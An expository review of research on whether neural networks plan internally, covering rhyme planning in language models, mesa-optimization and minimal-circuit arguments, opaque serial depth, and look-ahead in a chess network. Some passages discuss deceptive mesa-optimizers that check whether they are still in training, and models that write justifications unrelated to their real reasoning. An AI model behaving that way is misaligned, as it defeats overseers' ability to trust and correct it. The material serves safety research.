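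$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

to the activations of a single token at the end of the first line. In most models, the steered second lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the original one.

One test of backward planning took the second line of a rhyming couplet, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word and the whole first line, and had the model complete it again. Without the first line, only the wording of the second could lead the model back to the rhyme. Every model returned to the right group of rhyming words more often than chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the old one, at least in models that rhymed well.

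The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen comes partly from differences between the tests. In their version, the first line was still there and the steering was still on, so the model could find the rhyme without help from the second line's wording. Their test could therefore easily miss a modest contribution from that wording. The test by Maar and colleagues is more sensitive, but it may also detect something other than planning. A first line that ends in "wing" is probably about birds, so the second line probably will be too, and "sing" is then a likely last word even if the model did not plan it. Steering may also carry over some of the subject along with the rhyme, since the steering vector comes from lines that end in particular words.

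Maar and colleagues also tested questions whose answers need "a" or "an". Steering toward a noun that begins with a consonant made models use "an" less and "a" more, and this kind of steering affected the article in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen had set a harder test, in which the model had to choose the right article without steering. Together, the results suggest that in many small models the noun influences the article, but too weakly to determine it alone. If so, this influence strengthens gradually with size instead of appearing at some threshold.

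Planning also strengthened with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on the planning measures than base versions with the same number of parameters. All the rhyming measures rose and fell together, so models that rhyme better seem to plan better. Larger models are also more skilled at the task, which makes it hard to attribute planning to size itself. Maar and colleagues point out that relatively simple programs already wrote passable poetry, which suggests that rhyming doesn't require much planning.

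### A rhyme that is stored but not used

Steering the rhyme at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, mostly in the lower layers. This is weak evidence of planning, because changing the word's activations in those layers may simply make the model process the line as though it ended in a different word. A model that plans nothing and looks back when it needs a rhyme would respond in the same way. Steering at the line break is more informative. The line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere, and it is available before the second line begins. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in the Gemma2 model with 9 billion parameters and the Gemma3 model with 27 billion.

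Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the line break in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at different positions, and measured how much better a probe did at the line break than at the first word after it. This advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models had an advantage clearly above zero.

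They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They paired first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and replaced the activations at one position in one line with those from the other. The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in all layers.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
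|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model uses the rhyme information in its activations at the line break. The others take the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout, even when their activations at the line break clearly contain it. Ma and Rui suggest that if a model's attention at the line break falls strongly on the last word, its activations there will pick up the rhyme whether or not any later step uses it. A study that used only probes would have reported that planning grows smoothly with model size.

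In the largest Gemma-3 model, the source of the rhyme changes partway through the network. Replacing the activations of the last word is very effective up to about layer 30. Its effect then drops sharply, while the effect of replacing those of the line break rises to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, which are units that move information between positions. These heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and replacing only what they copied produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases. The patching experiments used only five pairs of lines, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%. A steering experiment with more data found the same difference between this model and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

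Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues report that Gemma2 with 9 billion parameters does, while Llama-3 with 70 billion doesn't. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. It's also unclear what a model gains from this arrangement. Both studies show that models represent a rhyme sound at the line break, while Lindsey and colleagues found specific words represented there. A rhyme sound narrows the words that could end the line but doesn't determine which one, so it is weaker evidence of a plan.

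When Maar and colleagues looked more closely at how the Gemma2 model uses the rhyme, they found two attention heads that read from the end of the first line throughout the second line. These heads influence the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. In four couplets, replacing the output of just these heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. So even in a model that uses the line break, much of the rhyme's effect comes late in the line.

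### How far ahead, and how many paths

These studies examine models trained on ordinary text, where it is hard to say how much planning a good prediction requires. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, instead trained small transformers on tasks with known planning demands. They wanted to measure how closely a model's processing of the prompt is related to the tokens it produces later.

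To do this, they trained another network to summarize a large set of activations as one of a limited number of codes. They made one code, $Z_A$, for all the activations that the prompt produces below the last layer, and another, $Z_B$, for the last-layer activations that determine a later token. They then counted how often the codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information

$$I = H(Z_B) - H(Z_B \mid Z_A).$$

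Here $H(Z_B)$ is the uncertainty about the later token's code, in bits, and $H(Z_B \mid Z_A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt's code is known. The result would be 1 bit if each code had two equally common values and one always determined the other, and 0 if the codes were unrelated. The values depend on how the codes are made, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare them only within an experiment.

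When the models generated sentences from an artificial grammar, their processing of the prompt contained information mostly about the next few tokens. The amount measured had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first, and it fell equally fast in a larger model with 0.3 billion parameters. In path-finding tasks, however, the processing of the prompt contained substantial information about later nodes. On short paths, it contained more about the second intermediate node than about the first, and the researchers suggest that the model works backward from the goal. The task seems to determine how far ahead these models compute, although comparing two small models on one task can't rule out an effect of size.

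Ma and Rui found similar evidence in ordinary text. They trained probes to predict the tokens that a model would produce after a passage of general prose. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. The probes did far better on couplets, where the rhyming word comes on average eight tokens after the line break. A failed probe doesn't prove that a plan is absent, but these results give no sign that large models generally plan several words ahead.

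The path-finding tasks also provide evidence about the fourth step of the ladder. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave each graph two correct paths and one decoy, with no shared nodes. They tested whether activations from the prompt contained more information about the unchosen correct path than about the decoy. The ratio between the two was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long paths. For another version of the model, trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.3 and 1.8. The model therefore keeps information about a correct path that it doesn't use.

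This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a language model's architecture can hold several complete options, but it doesn't show that the model compares them. A model that merged sets of reachable nodes, as the network that Saparov and colleagues examined does, would mark both correct paths without preferring either. The task also gives no reason to rank the two paths, because they are equally good. Mutual information measures only whether two things vary together, and the researchers did not alter the representation of one path to see whether the model would switch to the other.

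### What larger models gain

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only language model here in which the plan for a specific word clearly shaped a whole line, but its number of parameters is not public, so it can't help show how planning changes with size. Among the open models, greater size mostly improves planning of a single word or short phrase. No study found that larger language models compare more alternatives, but the studies that varied size did not test for this. The evidence is therefore at least as consistent with improved stored associations as with search. Larger models have more features for specific upcoming words, and these features activate more reliably and are more strongly linked to the words that lead up to them.

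Qwen-3 and Gemma2 seem to use a different circuit for each planning task, whereas a general planning ability that came with size should use the same one across tasks. Hanna and Ameisen think that Qwen-3 uses different mechanisms for choosing articles and writing couplets. In Gemma2, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, and that a different head is important there. The circuits are still similar in that later parts of the network use an early representation of the goal.

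Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is costly to implement and that models may learn it only after they have used up simpler ways to reduce their loss. The article example gives an idea of the numbers. Under the assumptions above, perfect anticipation of the noun saves on average

$$0.1 \times 3.3 + 0.9 \times 0.15 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

per article. If one word in 50 is such an article, that is less than 0.01 bits per word of text. To collect this, the model has to guess the noun early and connect it to the article, and the same circuit won't help with rhymes. A small model can use its limited capacity better elsewhere. A larger one gets further down the list of possible improvements and eventually reaches the ones that need planning, starting with those that are common and simple. This would explain why the 14-billion Qwen-3 model plans for articles but hardly ever for couplets.

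On this account, both parts of the capacity prediction matter because a model's size determines how many useful mechanisms it can learn, and its training text determines how high planning ranks among them. No one has tested this hypothesis directly, which would require varying how often planning helps predict the training text while keeping the model's size fixed.

The usual method of pretraining may also weaken the incentive to plan. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real text, not from its own earlier output. If it fails to predict "an", the next position still contains "an", and the model can go on to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in models that train by reinforcement learning on their own text, because these models have to continue from their own mistakes. If such a model writes "a" when the only good answer is "accountant",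 it must then choose a different noun or make a grammatical error, and it loses reward either way.

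## Time penalties and limits on computation

A forward pass takes the same amount of computation whatever algorithm the weights carry out, so ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for planning. Hubinger and colleagues considered the effect of adding such a penalty. They described search at run time as work that gradient descent delegates to the network, so penalizing it would favor doing more of the work during training and storing the results as heuristics. They added that developers in 2019 used far more computation to train most models than to run them, and thought this already favored heuristics.

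The toy model of diversity can include such a charge. In that model the network contributes $x$ bits of optimization to each instance, and a network that simply tries options needs $2^x$ candidates to supply them. If each candidate costs $\tau$, measured in the same units as the benefit, the total becomes

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x - \tau\,2^x.$$

With a very large number of instances $N$, the first term hardly matters, and the best $x$ satisfies $2^x = 1/(\tau \ln 2)$. A penalty of $\tau = 0.001$ per candidate gives about 1,440 candidates, or 10.5 bits. Cutting the penalty to a tenth adds only 3.3 bits. In the original model, diversity could increase search until the training budget ran out, but here the penalty limits search however diverse the instances are. A network can get around this limit by using heuristics to pick the candidates, so a time penalty may lead to a small, well-guided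 search instead of none.

### The minimal-circuit conjecture

Hubinger and colleagues took the argument to its limit when they conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of simple logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, which roughly measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures the time needed if many gates work at once. The intuition is that a minimal circuit has no spare gates, while a search uses most of its gates on options that it rejects.

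The intuition that limits on computation discourage search is stronger for limits on size than for limits on depth. Picking the best of 1,024 scored candidates takes 1,023 comparisons, but a knockout tournament can do them in ten parallel rounds. A circuit limited only in depth can therefore still search widely.

Hubinger examined a related question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had asked whether the fastest program for a task could be deceptive, which Hubinger takes to mean that it fails in a malign way outside its training situations. Hubinger's argument has four steps:

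1. Take a set of tasks for which the fastest method is to search for a good policy and then run it. An example is classifying images according to labeled examples that come with each task, for which people use machine learning.
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task that contains each of them as a separate part.
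4. The minimal circuit for the large task is the same as the minimal circuit for the set, so it also searches, and on one part it runs the deceptive policy.

The proof's conclusion is about deception, but its first step assumes that a minimal circuit can search, which contradicts the 2019 conjecture. One commenter noted that the proof uses neither this assumption nor any property of deception, so any other property could replace deception. The proof only turns a set of tasks into one task. Whether minimal circuits ever search depends on whether the tasks in the first step exist.

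Another commenter suggested that requiring a program to be as fast as possible would remove search along with other unnecessary computation, and keep only the result of the search. For example, people use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if someone could find it. A program that handles several tasks can first identify the task and then run the stored policy for it.

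Hubinger answered that storing policies takes more space as the number of tasks grows. Suppose that a learning algorithm takes a million gates and each stored policy takes 100 (both figures are invented). Beyond 10,000 tasks, the learning algorithm is smaller. He also gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, and said he would be surprised if something like gradient descent weren't the fastest method. The commenter agreed that a table would fail there but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to do better.

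The exchange left the conjecture open. The bowl-shaped function is probably the strongest candidate for a counterexample, because gradient descent is an optimizer in the 2019 sense. The conjecture covers all problems, so one counterexample would refute it. Proving that a circuit is minimal is extremely hard, however, so nobody can just inspect the minimal circuit for an interesting problem. Trained networks are also far from minimal, and a time penalty in training would only push them toward minimality.

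### Cheaper objectives

Hubinger and colleagues called a time penalty a "double-edged sword" because it may make mesa-optimizers rarer, but may also make the objectives of those that do appear match the training objective less closely. A network that pursued the training objective itself would have to work out, each time it ran, which actions serve it. Training can avoid this computation by giving the network a simpler objective that usually leads to the same actions.

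"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a time penalty could favor a network with a substitute objective that takes less computation, even if a network with the correct objective would score better without the penalty. The paper uses evolution as an example. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that the injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Because the injury hurts, the child can learn to avoid it without making this calculation.

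Selecting for speed could also favor the intended objective. Hubinger points out in his essay on minimal circuits that a deceptive model has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, while a model that pursues the intended goal does not. Both arguments are theoretical, and they concern different failures, since pursuing a substitute objective that is easy to compute saves time and deception takes extra time.

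### Three kinds of limit

"Time penalty" can refer to three different things, which put pressure on a network in different ways.

| What training limits | Example | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken in the environment | A penalty for each move in a game | All computation between two moves |
| Computation inside the network | A charge for each extra run of the layers | Answers stored in the weights |
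| The longest possible computation | A transformer's fixed number of layers | Everything that fits within the limit |

The 2019 argument is mainly about charges for computation inside the network. Most of the evidence concerns the other two.

### Pacing in Sokoban

The Sokoban agent's walks in circles show how a network can respond to a penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps.

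Time was expensive for this agent. Taufeeque and colleagues charged it 0.1 points per step and gave it 10 for finishing a level, while Guez and colleagues had used a penalty of only 0.01. Taufeeque and colleagues also discounted future reward by 3% per step. At the start of a level, a reward of 10 that arrives after 30 steps is worth

$$10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4.0,$$

and if it arrives six steps later it is worth 3.3. A six-step pause therefore costs about 0.7 points through the discount, plus up to 0.6 in penalties. It is worthwhile only if it makes the agent considerably more likely to solve the level.

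The agent seems to pause when its plan is poor. At the start of a cycle, the plan decoded by the researchers' probe had an F1 score of 51.1, compared with 68.1 at matching times in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The plan also grew longer faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. The researchers matched the steps by time and not by the quality of the plan, so some of this difference may arise because a poor plan has more room to improve.

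Their interventions are more convincing. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, they stopped the agent just before a cycle and made it wait for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of the levels, it then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had originally made after the cycle. The cycles evidently give the agent time to compute, though a minority may be accidents.

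The original agent had no way to stand still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 for waiting and 0.1 for moving. When the penalty for waiting was smaller, the agents waited more and walked in circles less, but the total number of steps they spent on both stayed roughly the same. This is only weak evidence that the size of the penalty doesn't affect how long agents think, because waiting also delays later rewards, which are discounted. Halving the penalty therefore reduces the total loss from waiting by much less than half.

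A step penalty can even encourage planning, because a good plan solves the level in fewer moves and the nine layers that the network runs for each move incur no penalty. Raising the penalty would penalize both pauses and wasted moves more heavily, so its overall effect on planning is hard to predict. Taufeeque and colleagues varied only the penalty for waiting, not the penalty for moving.

### Charging for computation itself

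The usual way to penalize a network for computation is adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced in 2016. It lets a recurrent network learn how many times to run before answering, and training adds a penalty for each run. Taufeeque and colleagues relate their agent to this work because the agent learned to adjust its thinking time without any mechanism designed for that purpose.

No known study has gradually raised a penalty on computation and then looked for plans inside the networks. The DRC would suit this experiment well. Researchers could let it choose how many times to run its layers before each move, from one to nine, and test penalties of several sizes. If the 2019 argument is right, then among agents that play about equally well, those trained under larger penalties should form shorter plans and consider fewer competing routes. The network might instead learn to extend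 its routes further in each run, in which case the penalty would have selected for a faster search without removing it.

### Opaque serial depth

A transformer is not penalized for using its layers, but it cannot use more than it has. Counting layers measures this limit only crudely, because some kinds of layer can do more computation than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a more exact measure based on circuit depth.

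Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a network's computation into simple operations that each combine at most two numbers, such as addition or multiplication. The serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at once and then their sums. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps. Their example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer has a depth of 2, for a multiplication and a simple nonlinear function. The second has a depth of 4, because it also has to add four numbers, and the output has a depth of 3, for a total of 9.

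To get the opaque depth, they mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the words a model writes. If $f^u$ is the computation that leads to a readable point $u$ from the readable points before it, the opaque serial depth is

$$\max_u \; \mathrm{Depth}(f^u).$$

Researchers have calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of computation that models in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, can run without writing anything down. The bounds are for the longest text each model accepts.

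| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Most of the additional parameters let it do more operations in parallel rather than in sequence. In the smallest model, doubling the length of the text adds only 8 sequential operations.

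In a recurrent network, by contrast, the chain of computation continues from one word to the next, so it grows with the length of the text, as the DRC's grows from move to move. In a model that reasons by feeding its activations back in without turning them into words, the chain's length is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of passes. If a model can store activations permanently and read them later, its number of layers and the length of the text do not limit the chain's length.

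Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. Under widely believed mathematical conjectures, circuits of very low depth cannot solve the general problem of planning when actions have uncertain results. The theorem describes what happens as problems grow, so it doesn't establish how much a particular model can plan. A depth limit also restricts long chains of steps but not breadth. The path-finding transformers described earlier explored many branches at once in a few layers by merging sets of reachable nodes. A cap on depth should therefore favor wide, shallow searches over heuristics on some problems.

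The hardest part of applying the measure is deciding what counts as readable. A text diffusion model, for example, writes a block of text and then revises it in repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth of one such model at 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can read its intermediate versions. If they can't, the depth is up to about 48 times as large, although the model typically needs only 12 to 16 passes instead of 48.

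Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, set out rules for this decision. The model must first have learned to produce the text by imitating material that people can understand. Later training must not add new kinds of output or turn the words into a code for some other kind of data. Text that meets these conditions counts as readable even if ordinary training has since made it garbled, so that developers can calculate the depth before they train a model. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, activation vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

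$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right).$$

With 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives $60 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 4{,}920$. Doubling the vector length adds about 5% to the result, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth has grown only slowly in recent years. Developers of closed models publish less, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Some reports suggest that Astra runs its layers in a loop, which would make it easier to add depth.

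### Search in written reasoning

Models can exceed the limit by writing. Each token that a model produces goes back into its first layer, so a chain of computation can continue through the text. If the smallest Gemma 3 model writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, the chain can reach about 4.5 million operations, although at most 4,490 of them occur between one token and the next. The text therefore serves as memory, one of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favor learned optimization. Sheffield and colleagues observe that developers have added serial computation mainly in this way rather than by building deeper networks.

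A model can also search in its written reasoning by trying one approach, finding a contradiction, and returning to an earlier step to try another. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning, corrects itself in this way, and its developers called such moments "aha moments". Bush and colleagues compare them to their Sokoban agent dropping a route that turns out to be blocked.

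When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers need no probes to find the alternatives. The model may write down two solutions, the reasons for preferring one, and the goal it judges them by, which would put all five steps of the ladder on the page. But the written comparison may not determine the choice, since the model could settle on an answer in its activations and then write a justification for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a readable point in a computation shows only part of its state, not the whole algorithm. Researchers could test whether the written comparison affects the choice by editing the text, much as activation patching edits activations. For instance, they could change "this route is blocked" to "this route is open" and see whether the model changes its choice.

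It is also debatable whether such a search is internal under the 2019 definition, because the network generates and judges the options but stores them in its own output. If the system includes the text the network writes, a model that actually chooses by comparing written options is an optimizer. Someone who applies the definition to a single forward pass would say that the network only writes the next step of a search.

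A model that corrects itself could have learned to backtrack during pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, since people often change their minds in writing. Rewards for correct answers could then have made it backtrack more often. To tell where the behavior came from, researchers would have to compare how often a model backtracks before and after reinforcement learning, and repeat the comparison with a model whose pretraining text contained little backtracking.

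### Length penalties

A length penalty lowers a model's reward for every token it writes. It comes close to the time penalty of the 2019 argument, except that it charges for text and leaves the computation within each forward pass free. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token costs $\lambda$, the average reward is

$$p - \lambda n,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $n$ is the number of tokens.

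Suppose writing out and comparing a second solution takes 500 tokens. On a hard problem, this raises the probability of a correct answer from 60% to 80%, which is worthwhile if $\lambda$ is below 0.0004. On an easy problem, it raises the probability from 95% to 97%, which is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below 0.00004. A penalty between these values should remove the comparison from easy problems and keep it on hard ones, provided the model can distinguish the two. A penalty above 0.0004 would remove it from both.

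Two of the path-finding experiments described earlier suggest that shortening the text can move the search into the network's layers or replace it with a heuristic. The search moved into the layers when Xu and colleagues gradually removed the written steps. A heuristic replaced the search in the network that Cheng and Zhang trained to write only the shortest path, with no exploration of other branches.

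Neither experiment penalized each token or used a large reasoning model, so they show two possible outcomes but not which one a length penalty would produce in practice. The first outcome is possible only while the search fits into one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues describe a method that deliberately trains models to do several written steps in a single pass, which they note does not increase opaque serial depth. Their measure does not depend on length penalties, so it stays the same whether a model still searches in its text, searches silently or has stopped searching.

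## Hard-coded tree search and look-ahead in game-playing networks

Hubinger and colleagues suggested writing the search algorithm by hand as one way to make unintended optimization less likely. The network would supply only the objective, such as an estimate of how good a chess position is, and the hand-written algorithm would look for moves that lead to good positions. The more optimizing this algorithm does, the less the network gains from learning to optimize as well.

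Hubinger and colleagues also considered networks that play without hard-coded search. The best game-playing programs of 2019 relied on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and they thought that learned heuristics alone might never be enough for Go, chess and shogi. They imagined a DQN agent, a network that learns the value of each action directly from reward, that played chess well. They wrote that, given reasonable limits on computation, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search". If both arguments are right, a strong network should contain a lot of search if it plays without a hard-coded search algorithm, and little otherwise.

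### How AlphaZero trains its network

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started from random weights, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes. Its network takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives a probability for each legal move $a$, and the value $V_\theta(s)$ predicts the result of the game. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write out the training procedure, which repeats these steps:

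1. Before each move, the program runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play, always choosing the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried the move, $N(s)$ is the number that have passed through the position, and $c$ sets how much the program explores.

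2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages of all the moves that led there.
3. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a set of move probabilities, called $\pi_{\text{MCTS}}$, and picks its move from them. Each move's probability is proportional to its visit count raised to the power $1/\tau$, so a lower $\tau$ puts more weight on the most visited move.

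4. When the game ends with result $z$, the program stores every position together with its $\pi_{\text{MCTS}}$ and $z$.
5. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(V_\theta(s) - z\right)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{MCTS}}(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Suppose that $c$ is 3 and the network gives one move a probability of 90%. All simulations so far have gone to this move, and its average value is 0.5. Unvisited moves count as having a value of 0. If the network gives another move a probability of 10%, that move gets its first simulation after about 15 simulations of the first move. If the network gives it only 1%, this takes about 440.

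Suppose the neglected move had a probability of 10% and turns out to win. Later simulations mostly go to it, and after 800 it has 600 visits. With $\tau = 1$, the training target gives it 75%, so gradient descent raises the network's probability for it. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search improves on the network's policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. The better policy then guides the next search, which produces better targets.

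AlphaZero's loss compares the output of a single forward pass with the result of a search that uses hundreds of evaluations, so the loss falls as the network gets closer to finding the search's answer by itself. The argument for hard-coded search fits a different arrangement, in which training rewards only the move that the network and the search choose together. A network trained that way could leave calculation to the search, but doing so doesn't lower AlphaZero's loss.

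Training a network to predict the result of a search could reward learned look-ahead. It could equally reward good pattern recognition, because the target contains only the result and not the lines of play that the search explored. For example, a network may learn that a knight move attacking the king and queen together is usually strong without working out the opponent's reply.

### Playing strength with and without search

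Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's method. On an April 2026 list of computer engines cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Leela with its search had an Elo rating of 3444, and Stockfish, which uses a more traditional search algorithm, had 3652. A 400-point lead in Elo means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

Leela's policy network can also play without search by choosing its most probable move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating above 2600 for one version on the chess website Lichess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports lower ratings for the same version, from 2099 in blitz to 2306 in the faster bullet games, with some randomness added to its first five moves. Lichess ratings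 are relative to the site's other players, so subtracting them from 3444 would not measure what search adds.

The network is strong without search, but that does not show how it chooses its moves, so Jenner and colleagues examined its internals.

### A future move inside Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues studied a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes the 64 squares of the chessboard the way a language model processes words, so each square has its own activations. Its developers had trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier network, an objective close to AlphaZero's. The network scores each move from the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also represent future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

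The puzzle set began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. Each player's turn counts as a move, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second. Removing the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, and then those that the main network failed, left about 22,500 that probably need more than simple heuristics.

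In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network is given only the position before these moves. If it looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although the rook doesn't move there until two moves later.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They generated many small changes to each board, such as moving one piece, and kept those that changed the main network's choice a lot and the weaker network's choice very little. They then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the altered board into a run on the original, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability.

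Jenner and colleagues found that in layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. In early layers the important square is the one where the boards differ, in middle layers it is where the third move lands, and in late layers it is where the first move lands.

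They traced part of this shift to a single attention head in layer 12, which often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking only this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to work out the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. In puzzles whose best line continues after the third move, they took the heads for the piece that makes that move and blocked them from carrying information away from the square where it lands. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little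 effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, it assigns each square $y$ the probability

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right),$$

where $h_y$ holds the activations at square $y$, the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$ are learned, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so it isn't simply solving the puzzles itself.

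These results put the network on the third step of the ladder, because it represents a future move and this representation affects its choice. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines of play, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. Their filters kept hard puzzles that the network solves and favored sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles where the two moves land on different squares, and ordinary quiet positions may not need look-ahead.

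### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, because the count includes the opponent's moves. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes recovered some information about the seventh move, with accuracy that was low but better than for a network with random weights. Seven moves is therefore about the limit of what this network represents.

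The mechanism depends heavily on the pattern of the moves. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player continues elsewhere. It seems to respond the same way whether this occurs at the start of the line or two moves later, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several depths. But some puzzles hardly involve this head, and others rely on different heads. The head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate.

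A general search algorithm would treat a capture on the same square like any other reply. The network's dependence on patterns suggests that it instead uses specialized procedures that each look ahead in certain kinds of position. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also looked for competing lines in 609 puzzles. Each puzzle had two about equally good first moves, and the network gave each a probability of around one half. Each move had its own continuation, and the first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

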